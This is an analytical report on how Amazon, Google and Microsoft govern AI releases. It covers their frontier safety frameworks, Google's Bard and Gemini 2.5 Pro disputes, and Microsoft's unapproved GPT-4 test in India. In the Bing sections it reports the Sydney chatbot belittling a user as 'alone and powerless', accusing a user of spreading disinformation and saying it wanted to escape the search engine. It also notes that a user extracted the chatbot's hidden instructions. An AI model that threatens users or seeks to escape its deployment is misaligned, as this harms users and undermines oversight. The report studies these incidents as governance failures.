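Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework dates from the Paris summit of February 2025. It covers only the frontier models Amazon develops, not the models from other companies that its cloud unit sells. If a model crosses a dangerous threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice president for the team that developed it, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes a go/no-go decision. The framework doesn't specify which leaders must agree, or whether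 the security chief could block a launch that the senior vice president wanted.

Parts of these documents are out of date because of Amazon's reorganization. The framework lists an AGI lab in San Francisco as one of its channels for safety research, but Amazon has since shut that lab. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report on its risk management submitted through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, acknowledges that many of Amazon's businesses build and use AI but covers only the Nova models, most of which Amazon has been winding down.

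The launch of Ergo in December 2026 is the first obvious test of whether the old promises apply to the new team's work. Amazon had publicly called for "rigorous testing" of AI that September, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Its framework promises information about safety and security evaluations with each launch of a frontier model. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model", so it is hard to argue that the promise doesn't apply. The announcement leads with results on coding, science and office work, but the framework places safety results in documents such as a model's service card. Whether Amazon kept its promise therefore depends on the documentation released with the model.

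Some of the safeguards on Amazon's list are also weaker for Ergo, because customers can run the model on their own hardware without Amazon's filters on requests and answers. Amazon can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. Safety training stays in the model, and the framework describes training intended to survive malicious fine-tuning, but the case for testing before release is stronger when the company gives up this much control.

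SpaceX's safety framework is in xAI's name, so it wouldn't automatically bind the rocket or satellite businesses if they built AI products of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists xAI among the companies that published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Alibaba had no framework on METR's December 2025 list, which doesn't show what rules the company applies internally.

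| Question | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models does the framework cover? | Frontier models, judged partly against Google's other models | Models covered by frontier AI laws, and heavily fine-tuned ones | Meta's frontier models | Frontier models developed by Amazon |
| Who approves release? | An unnamed "governance function" | Executive Officers or their delegates | The Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, the Director of Alignment and Risk | "Senior leadership" |
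| What can avoid a full new assessment? | Small private releases, and later versions without a material gain in capability | Lighter fine-tuning of another company's model | Minor changes and limited trials on users | Updates that don't meaningfully improve capabilities |
| Who checks compliance? | Google, in a yearly review that goes to "corporate governance bodies" | Internal audit and the board | An internal governance function and the board | An Amazon-wide Responsible AI programme |

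Every person or group listed in the table's last row is part of the company being checked. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". It found that they sometimes fail to set numerical thresholds, require independent audits or make clear who decides. Microsoft's framework is clearer than the others about who decides, and Meta's includes some numerical thresholds.

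*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed assessment, scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only a little over half of the available marks. Part of the shortfall may be due to the science being young, since nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack the way engineers estimate the chance of a valve failing. The scores also rate the written frameworks, so a company with strict practices but a vague framework would score badly. They predate the 2026 versions from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

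### One product under two sets of rules

Suppose a cloud division wants to sell an assistant for biology laboratories, built on a model the company has already approved. The division doesn't train the model further, but gives it instructions and access to scientific papers and to software that controls laboratory robots. The main new danger is that the product might help someone carry out a dangerous experiment that the model alone could only describe.

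At Google, the framework has already helped somewhat, because Google DeepMind tested the model before its first release. Its testers try to anticipate products by giving models the kinds of tools that developers are likely to add. If they anticipated laboratory robots, the model's approval may cover much of the danger.

If they didn't, it isn't clear that the division's work requires another capability assessment. Google checks for new capabilities when it finishes a round of further training, and this division has done none. Google also treats versions that come mainly from the same original training run as the same model.

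The framework might also apply if the model had already reached one of the dangerous levels. The governance function would then have to approve its external deployments, taking their scope into account. The framework defines an external deployment as a model release to people outside Google. A cautious reader would count the laboratory assistant as a new deployment, because new customers are getting the model in a new form. A product manager trying to meet a launch date could argue that it isn't one, because Google released the model months ago. The text supports both readings and doesn't specify who chooses between them.

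The assistant then goes through Google's reviews for applications. Expert reviewers could notice the robots and send the assistant back for biological testing, and a good reviewer probably would. Google's published account doesn't show that reviewers must do this, or that Google DeepMind's forum would hear about it.

Microsoft's requirements depend on where the model came from. If Microsoft built it and the model falls under one of the frontier laws, the company must repeat its first-stage tests at least every six months, taking new tools and fine-tuning into account. If the model has had a deeper assessment, Microsoft must do another when the model's risk profile changes materially. The laboratory robots might count as such a change, although Microsoft's examples concern fine-tuning. If they don't count, a product launched just after one round of tests could be on sale for nearly six months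 before the next.

If the assistant runs on an Anthropic or OpenAI model, Microsoft's framework doesn't apply, because the division hasn't fine-tuned the model. The framework still wouldn't apply if the division trained the model lightly on laboratory records. Microsoft would then rely on the other developer's tests for severe risks, and that developer may know nothing about the robots.

The Responsible AI Standard applies, so the division must complete an impact assessment. If the team recognizes that the assistant could lead to physical injury, it must refer the product to the Office of Responsible AI, which gives someone outside the division a chance to intervene. But the team fills in the assessment itself, and if its members think of the assistant as a scheduling tool for robots, they may sincerely answer that it poses no such risk.

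Both companies can reasonably argue that most of the many AI features they release have nothing to do with weapons, and that running a full biological assessment on each would waste scarce experts' time. Microsoft gives this kind of reason for limiting its framework to highly capable models. Always requiring a new test for a short list of additions, such as control of laboratory equipment, would take much less of their time. Meta's framework comes closest to having such a list, since it names biological analysis and code execution as examples of changes that may require a new report, but somebody must first decide that the change is significant.

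## Did Google's safety commitments bind its product teams?

Google's safety commitments affected what some teams released, but senior managers could override its reviewers when a launch mattered enough. In 2022, reviewers helped keep an image generator from the public. In March 2023, Google launched a chatbot that reviewers had judged unready. Two years later, it let anyone use its most capable model three weeks before publishing any results from the model's safety tests.

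### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's managers then spent years trying to regain some legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

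If the managers had succeeded, DeepMind's directors might have had legal grounds to refuse a release that Alphabet wanted. But an independent DeepMind wouldn't have bound Google's product teams. Google had a second AI research group, Brain, and launched its Bard chatbot a month before it announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind in April 2023. DeepMind couldn't have stopped Bard, and its safety researchers might have had even less contact with the product teams.

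### The reviewers of the AI principles

In 2018, the year Google published its AI principles, Jen Gennai founded a team called Responsible Innovation to apply them. The team's specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product and engineering teams, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. In 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. The purpose was more centralized governance across all product areas, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The move made sense in theory, since a compliance office doesn't depend on any one product's sales.

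The same update describes a case in which the reviews worked. Google's researchers had built Imagen, which makes pictures from text. Reviewers saw that it could produce deepfakes, violent scenes and pornography, and Google blocked it from drawing people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it were disappointed, because rival models could already draw people. The researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, confirmed that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones, and began to allow pictures of people whose faces weren't photorealistic. Google still didn't release Imagen, partly because early tests suggested that the model favoured lighter skin and matched professions to Western gender stereotypes.

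Google chose the Imagen example itself, and it doesn't show that the reviewers could have overruled a determined executive. But rivals already had similar models in use, so holding Imagen back probably put Google at a disadvantage. Bard was a harder test of the commitments because Google's leaders wanted to release it quickly.

### Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by December Google's leaders had declared a "code red". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg article published in Insurance Journal, describes what followed, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. According to employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive a flawed product if Google called it an "experiment".

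Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. At a December meeting of the Responsible Innovation team, Gennai suggested that Google might have to accept lower scores in some of them to release products faster. Child safety would stay at 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. A lower threshold can still be part of a coherent commitment if it applies to every division. The child safety threshold also suggests that Google kept some rules intact while it hurried to release products.

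Employees tried Bard before its launch. One found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash, and another found that its scuba diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023, an employee pleaded in an internal message group for Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Google released Bard as an experiment shortly afterwards.

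People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai had overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. By either account, the reviewers could warn against the launch but couldn't block it.

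If Gennai's version is right, structural secrecy explains little here. Unlike NASA's senior managers before the Challenger launch, the leaders who approved Bard had a list of risks from people who thought it wasn't ready. Senior leaders wanted to launch Bard, so no division was defying headquarters, and Williamson's argument for large groups doesn't apply.

It is less clear that Google broke a promise. The White House and Seoul commitments didn't exist yet, and the 2018 principles let Google go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Its leaders may have sincerely believed that. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The weakness was that the group weighing the risks included leaders responsible for products and business.

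Many products might never have reached the reviewers. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and product releases, and work in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. A new Cloud product therefore had to be reviewed, while a consumer product elsewhere in Google might have skipped review.

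Google pledged in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, whose two leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had left in a dispute over the team's research. In January 2023, Google laid off at least three members of the responsible AI team, including the team's head of governance and programs. One former employee said managers had discouraged work on fairness because it got in the way of "real work", and that this had affected a performance review. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect, but one person's account can't show how common it was at Google.

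### Google divides up its safety staff

Google broke up Responsible Innovation in 2024. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Gennai left suddenly and 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, part of the global affairs division. That April, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models, and that Trust and Safety would get more investment in AI testing.

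Pichai also wrote that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. If carried out, this change would have fixed the most obvious flaw in the 2023 system, that so many reviews were optional. But Google introduced the whole reorganization as a way to improve "velocity and execution". The reorganization also split the staff who examined AI, placing some with the model developers and others in a central team, much as Google's current rules separate model reviews from product reviews.

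In October 2024 Google also moved the team behind the Gemini app into Google DeepMind. According to Mobile World Live, Pichai expected the move to speed up the deployment of new models in the app, and the app's head would now report to Hassabis. This matters for the dispute that followed in 2025 because the lab that trained Gemini and the team that released it in a mass-market product now had the same boss.

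### Gemini 2.5 Pro, day by day

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It didn't publish a model card at the time, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. The account below relies mainly on *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported Google's first replies, and TIME described the later additions to the card.

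| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | 0 | Released the model as "experimental", free for anyone to use |
| April 2 | 8 | Told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| April 3 | 9 | Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental" |
| April 9 | 15 | Had still not told Fortune whether British or American government institutes had tested the model |
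| April 16 | 22 | Published a six-page card for a "preview" version of essentially the same model, with no mention of outside testing |
| April 28 | 34 | Added a 17-page document that mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | About 90 | Published a longer technical report, again without naming the testers |
| August 29 | 157 | Told Fortune that the UK AI Security Institute was among the testers |

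The April 28 document included some of the most important results. Google had found "significant" improvements in the model's abilities, including hacking, though not to a dangerous level. Google's managers may have known this before the release, since the company says it tested the model first. The public had been using the model for over a month before these results were available to read.

The risk that a model helps a hacker depends on what it can do and who can use it, and Google let anyone use this experimental release. There is some reason to treat experimental releases differently, because developers may change the model within weeks and a full report could soon be out of date. A short model card warning that the results might change would have solved that problem.

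Google had already used the label in 2023, when it launched Bard as an experiment, a word meant to lower the public's expectations of the product. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* states in a footnote that the company released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". By 2025 a product executive was using the label to explain why a safety document didn't exist.

### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

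Sixty British lawmakers called Google's delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published on August 29, 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks. In April, a spokesperson had told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had reneged was "inaccurate".

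Google promised at Seoul to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which left it free to decide how much outside testing to seek. Google probably kept this promise. It said from the start that it had tested the model internally before release, and even PauseAI accuses it of violating only the spirit of the commitment.

Google used that freedom by releasing the model to the public on March 25, before the UK AI Security Institute had access. A spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with the institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. The institute's tests could still help Google fix problems, but they came too late to inform the release decision. Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, which makes it harder to argue that government testing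 was impractical.

Google has a weaker case on its promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. A company can keep this promise without involving outsiders, as long as it says that it involved none. For five months Google neither named a government tester nor said there wasn't one, although reporters had asked. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google can argue that it explained in the end, since the text sets no deadline, but PauseAI's reading is more reasonable. Under Google's reading, a company could wait until most people had moved on to the next model, which would make the promise nearly useless.

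The Seoul text's exception lets companies withhold risky or commercially sensitive information, so Google could properly have left out details of how the model might help hackers. But the exception doesn't seem to cover the name of a government institute, which Google later disclosed without apparent difficulty.

Google had made similar promises elsewhere. Nolan and Kahn thought the model "almost certainly" fell under the White House commitment on public reporting. Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 that called for public reports on what advanced systems can do and where they fail. Neither promise sets a deadline for these reports in the wording Nolan and Kahn quote.

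Much of the disagreement is about when Google deployed the model. If deployment means a finished commercial release, Google published its first card early and may have involved the British institute in time. If it means public access, Google did both late. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. Under those rules, calling the release experimental would have made no difference.

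Google DeepMind trained the model and also ran the app that offered it, so a product team in a remote division can't explain the delay. That year OpenAI, a single-business lab, also published the safety report for its Deep Research model weeks after release. Competition and vague promises probably mattered at least as much here as Google's divisional structure.

### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

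When Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind from Hassabis in August 2026, he was already Google's chief AI architect, a role Pichai had given him in 2025 to embed Gemini across the company's products. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would now have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Hassabis had sometimes worked against projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he had neglected the business.

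The change made one person responsible for developing the model and getting it into products. This could help safety, because outsiders and colleagues know whom to blame if something goes wrong. But that person also has the final say on delays and a strong reason to avoid them. Engineers quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) thought the lab was losing some independence. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

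At a meeting on August 6, staff learned that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into corporate Google. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would go to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the move to early September. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarized the Journal's report.

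Team members feared that they would lose independence and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to ask the right research questions and detect threats. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company responded that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

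The worry about access seems more serious, because a tester who doesn't know that developers have given a model a new tool may not think to test it. The effect on independence is harder to judge. The team moved from DeepMind, which wanted to release the models, to global affairs, which defends Google's interests before governments and whose managers may not welcome an alarming result either.

Google moved safety staff into DeepMind in 2024 to put them near the models, then moved safety staff out in 2026 to put them near other responsibility teams. Each reason is plausible, but Google's statement didn't explain why being near the models had stopped mattering. It is also unclear how many of the 90 had arrived in the 2024 move. Google reorganized some of its safety reviewers in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and each time the people affected had to build or rebuild working relationships with the teams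 they check. Little is public about how the responsibility team has fared since September.

### Reach, enforcement and outside checks

Google's commitments now appear to cover more of the company than they did in 2023. Google (2026) describes expert reviews for its AI launches, with stricter protections for users under 18 and a gradual release of products across languages and regions. If the reviews apply as broadly as described, consumer products can no longer avoid the scrutiny that Cloud products receive. However, the team that released Gemini 2.5 Pro was covered by the commitments and still delayed its report by putting the release in a different category.

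Google does worse on enforcement. Its senior leaders can clearly hold back a product. According to Cai's sources, by August 2026 they had delayed the next flagship Gemini model by two months because tests showed it trailed rivals in areas such as coding. Google has also held back a model, Imagen, over social harms. But senior leaders launched Bard despite a warning from their own reviewers. Google may have stopped other launches without announcing it, but the public record doesn't identify a safety reviewer who could have stopped Bard against those leaders' wishes.

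Employees have had little success enforcing the principles themselves. The 2018 principles ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed that language in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June after months of internal advocacy. Google had changed the rule for the whole company, so no division was breaking it, but employees have little to appeal to if headquarters can delete a principle when it becomes inconvenient.

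Outsiders could check Google's conduct better after the Gemini 2.5 dispute than before it. The outside testing and published results for Gemini 3, released in November 2025, were a clear improvement. They came within three months of the lawmakers' letter, but the timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the improvement.

Outsiders still find it hard to check whether Google publishes its reports on time. Google DeepMind's index of model cards gives the date of each card's latest update. The cards for seven Gemma models, including Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, have the same date, February 25, 2025, so the index doesn't show whether a card came out with its model. To check any later release, including Gemini 4, an outsider would need a copy of the documentation saved on the day the public got access.

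## Did Microsoft's review board control what Microsoft released?

OpenAI took part in Microsoft's review board, which gave the board one advantage over Google's reviewers, but it still didn't control everything Microsoft made available to users. In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, on Bing users in India, apparently before the board had approved it. Bing's chatbot did go through a review before its public launch in February 2023, but Microsoft had to restrict it within ten days.

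### A board shared by two companies

Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board in a statement to the British government dated October 26, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. At the time, OpenAI supplied Microsoft's most capable models and developed them on Microsoft's supercomputers. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in a product.

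Staff prepared a detailed file for the board on how the companies had looked for, measured and reduced risks. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the process in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required it, and had used it on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

Microsoft alone then did a second review, of the model inside a product. A chatbot connected to a search engine may behave differently from the bare model, and the product team can add filters and instructions whose effect reviewers need to measure. Each product group had responsible AI leads, who worked with a corporate vice president and the central Office of Responsible AI. Difficult cases could go to a Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

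This structure is fuller than the one Google had in early 2023, when many of its ethics reviews were voluntary. But Microsoft didn't tell the British government what the thresholds were, who sat on the joint board, or what would happen to a team that went ahead without approval. The last omission matters most because OpenAI could object to a release but had no authority over the managers who ran Bing. If those managers ignored the board, only Microsoft's executives could discipline them, so the board depended on Microsoft's headquarters to enforce its decisions against the company's divisions.

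### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India, under the code name Sydney, since late 2020. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gupta wrote that Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless".

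A Microsoft customer service representative answered the complaint but did not seem to know which product it was about. Futurism described an exchange dated December 5 in which the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter and accused a user who corrected it of spreading disinformation. Neither outlet could verify the transcripts, but they closely resemble what American users saw two months later.

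Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote after the American launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged the team had apparently missed some cases. A company spokesperson said at the time that the Indian tests had used "earlier models".

We can't tell from the complaints which model Gupta was talking to. That question became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times, in a story the NZ Herald republished, that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the safety board's approval, and that the board, once it learned of the tests from reports of Bing's strange behaviour, did nothing to stop a wider release.

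Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor is a little hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement to the British government, which dated the board's processes to 2021, though the process may have existed before the board had its final name or membership. In either case, Microsoft accepted that GPT-4 needed approval.

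Other accounts supported Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that one of OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists Altman's failure to mention it among the directors' grievances against him, along with a dispute over which GPT-4 features the joint board had approved.

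In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that the investigation named the director as Tasha McCauley and said OpenAI had advised against the test. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the episode had been "kind of completely ignored". Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft confirmed after The New Yorker's article that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, though Microsoft may have reversed itself earlier.

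| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested a chatbot in India before the 2023 launch | Microsoft's own statement | Established |
| Some of those tests used GPT-4 | Several insiders' accounts and Microsoft's reported confirmation, after an earlier denial | Very likely |
| The joint board hadn't approved the test | Kokotajlo, the Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker | Well supported, mostly by people from OpenAI |
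| OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test | The New Yorker | Alleged |
| The board learned of the test and let Microsoft go on to a wider release | Kokotajlo | Alleged |
| A particular Microsoft executive authorized the test | No public evidence | Unknown |

Most of the people behind these accounts had left OpenAI or fallen out with Altman, so they had reason to describe its oversight unfavourably. Microsoft's confirmation is stronger evidence because it embarrasses the company and contradicts its earlier denial.

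Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, discussed the India test in May 2026 as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. She thought GPT-4 itself posed little risk, but that the precedent mattered. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had called Campbell, who left OpenAI after it dissolved her team at the end of 2024. Her testimony was still restrained, and her volunteering that GPT-4 wasn't very dangerous suggests she wasn't trying to make the episode sound as bad as possible.

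Campbell's argument about precedent is strong. The known harms in India were insults and false information, and a reviewer might well have approved the test. But a product team that can skip the review whenever it believes the risk is low makes the judgment that the companies had assigned to the board. This habit would be much more dangerous with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

Microsoft could reasonably object that search engines constantly test changes on small groups of users, and that a board of senior people can't approve every test. It could have solved this by writing an exemption for small tests in advance, with limits on the kind of model and the number of users. The exemption would have applied to every team, and the board would have known what kinds of tests could go ahead without its review. There is no public sign that the companies had one.

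What the episode shows about headquarters depends on who authorized the test. If the Bing team decided alone, it is the clearest example so far of a division bypassing its company's safety process. If Scott or chief executive Satya Nadella knew, headquarters could have enforced the board's role and chose not to. Either way, Microsoft left the test out of its later statement to the British government. The statement may still have been literally accurate if Microsoft didn't count a small trial as a "release" or a "deployment". Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro raised much the same question in 2025 about what counts as a release.

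### Bing's chatbot reaches the public

Microsoft announced the new Bing on February 7, 2023, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), its staff and OpenAI's had begun exploring GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, trying to make the model by itself produce harmful answers. Experts from several disciplines then attacked the Bing application over numerous rounds, and other testers looked for failures in ordinary use.

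Microsoft also built a way to measure harmful content across many conversations. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and a program played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that staff refined until its labels largely matched human ones. Smith wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together and that much of the work was "without precedent". Nothing public suggests that these reviewers thought Bing was not ready, whereas Google's reviewers submitted a warning that Bard was not.

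Problems still appeared almost at once. In a timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat*, the programmer Simon Willison reports that a user had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions by February 10, and that by February 14 it had behaved erratically when somebody showed it a critical news article. On February 16 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Mollman (2023) reported two days later that Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to reassure the public.

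Microsoft restricted the chatbot on February 17, the day after Roose's column. It limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and one answer), according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The model's answers seemed to become confused in long conversations, so a short limit was a crude but sensible fix. The waiting list also helped because it kept the number of people who used the unrestricted version fairly small. Fortune's *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (2023) reported that by February 22 Microsoft was confident enough to bring the chatbot to phones.

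Scott told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true of a laboratory, but the Indian trial had exposed similar behaviour, which Gupta described on Microsoft's own website eleven weeks before the launch. The result apparently never reached the people who needed it. In describing its safeguards, Microsoft says it learned about problems with long chats "during the preview period", after the February release.

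Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy partly fits the Microsoft case, but the warning there seems to have stalled much earlier than the one at NASA, when a support representative didn't recognize the product and an analysis of user feedback missed the warning. If the joint board had approved the Indian test beforehand, it might have asked for the results before approving a larger launch. By skipping the review, Microsoft may therefore have missed information as well as the board's formal approval.

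OpenAI had also cautioned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot so early, but Microsoft went ahead, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Scott called that failure a catalyst for the company's later work on responsible AI. The critic Gary Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, points out that Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, five months before the first known complaint from India.

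The launch was the company's decision, not an act of defiance by one division, and Microsoft's top executives presented it as a challenge to Google. Bing mostly harmed Microsoft's reputation, and the company quickly limited the damage. The case is better evidence that a serious review can miss a problem than that Microsoft's managers ignored one.

### The ethics and society team

A month after the launch, Microsoft closed a team that had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Schiffer and Newton reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Platformer, 2023) that the ethics and society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020. A reorganization in October 2022 left roughly seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

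At the time of the October reorganization, a corporate vice president told the team that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott also co-chaired the council that settled difficult questions about responsible AI. His seniority gave the council authority, but he also had a strong interest in fast launches.

Microsoft explained that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. The explanation is plausible, and the central office survived. Specialists in a product team will usually hear about a new feature sooner than a separate ethics team. They are also more likely to depend on the product's managers for their pay and promotion, the arrangement that weakened NASA's safety staff. The final layoffs came too late to affect Bing's launch. The October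 cuts might have affected it, because they came while Microsoft was preparing the chatbot, but there is no direct evidence that the missing staff would have caught the problem.

### Microsoft reviews its own models

The joint board made the most sense while OpenAI supplied nearly all of Microsoft's frontier models. Microsoft has since built up its own research, including an AI Frontiers lab that works on both capability and safety, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). *Microsoft Ditches ChatGPT, Claude* (Ghosh, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company had begun to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in parts of Excel and Outlook.

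Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Executive Officers or their delegates now decide whether to deploy the frontier models Microsoft trains. This improves on the joint board in one respect. The officers work for the same company as the teams they have to stop, so a Bing or Excel manager should take a refusal from them more seriously than one from a body shared with a supplier.

Microsoft also loses OpenAI's outside view when it trains the model, ships the product and makes the decision itself. OpenAI's staff knew GPT-4 better than Microsoft's did and had no stake in Bing's launch date, though they had other reasons to please Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Without them, any independent view has to come from evaluators Microsoft chooses to bring in. The framework requires tests before deployment, so a repeat of the India test would depend on whether Microsoft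 counted a small trial as deployment and whether the team running it told anyone.

### Rules for models and rules for teams

In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's models, published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027. Its rules concern how a model should behave. Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026) reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model should fail at a task rather than work around a rule, and that Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training.

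The code doesn't bind anyone yet. Once Microsoft trains models on a final version, product teams that build on those models would get the trained behaviour automatically. Unlike with ordinary policies, they wouldn't have to read the code or agree with it. If the training works well, an Excel manager in a hurry couldn't easily remove the model's willingness to shut down.

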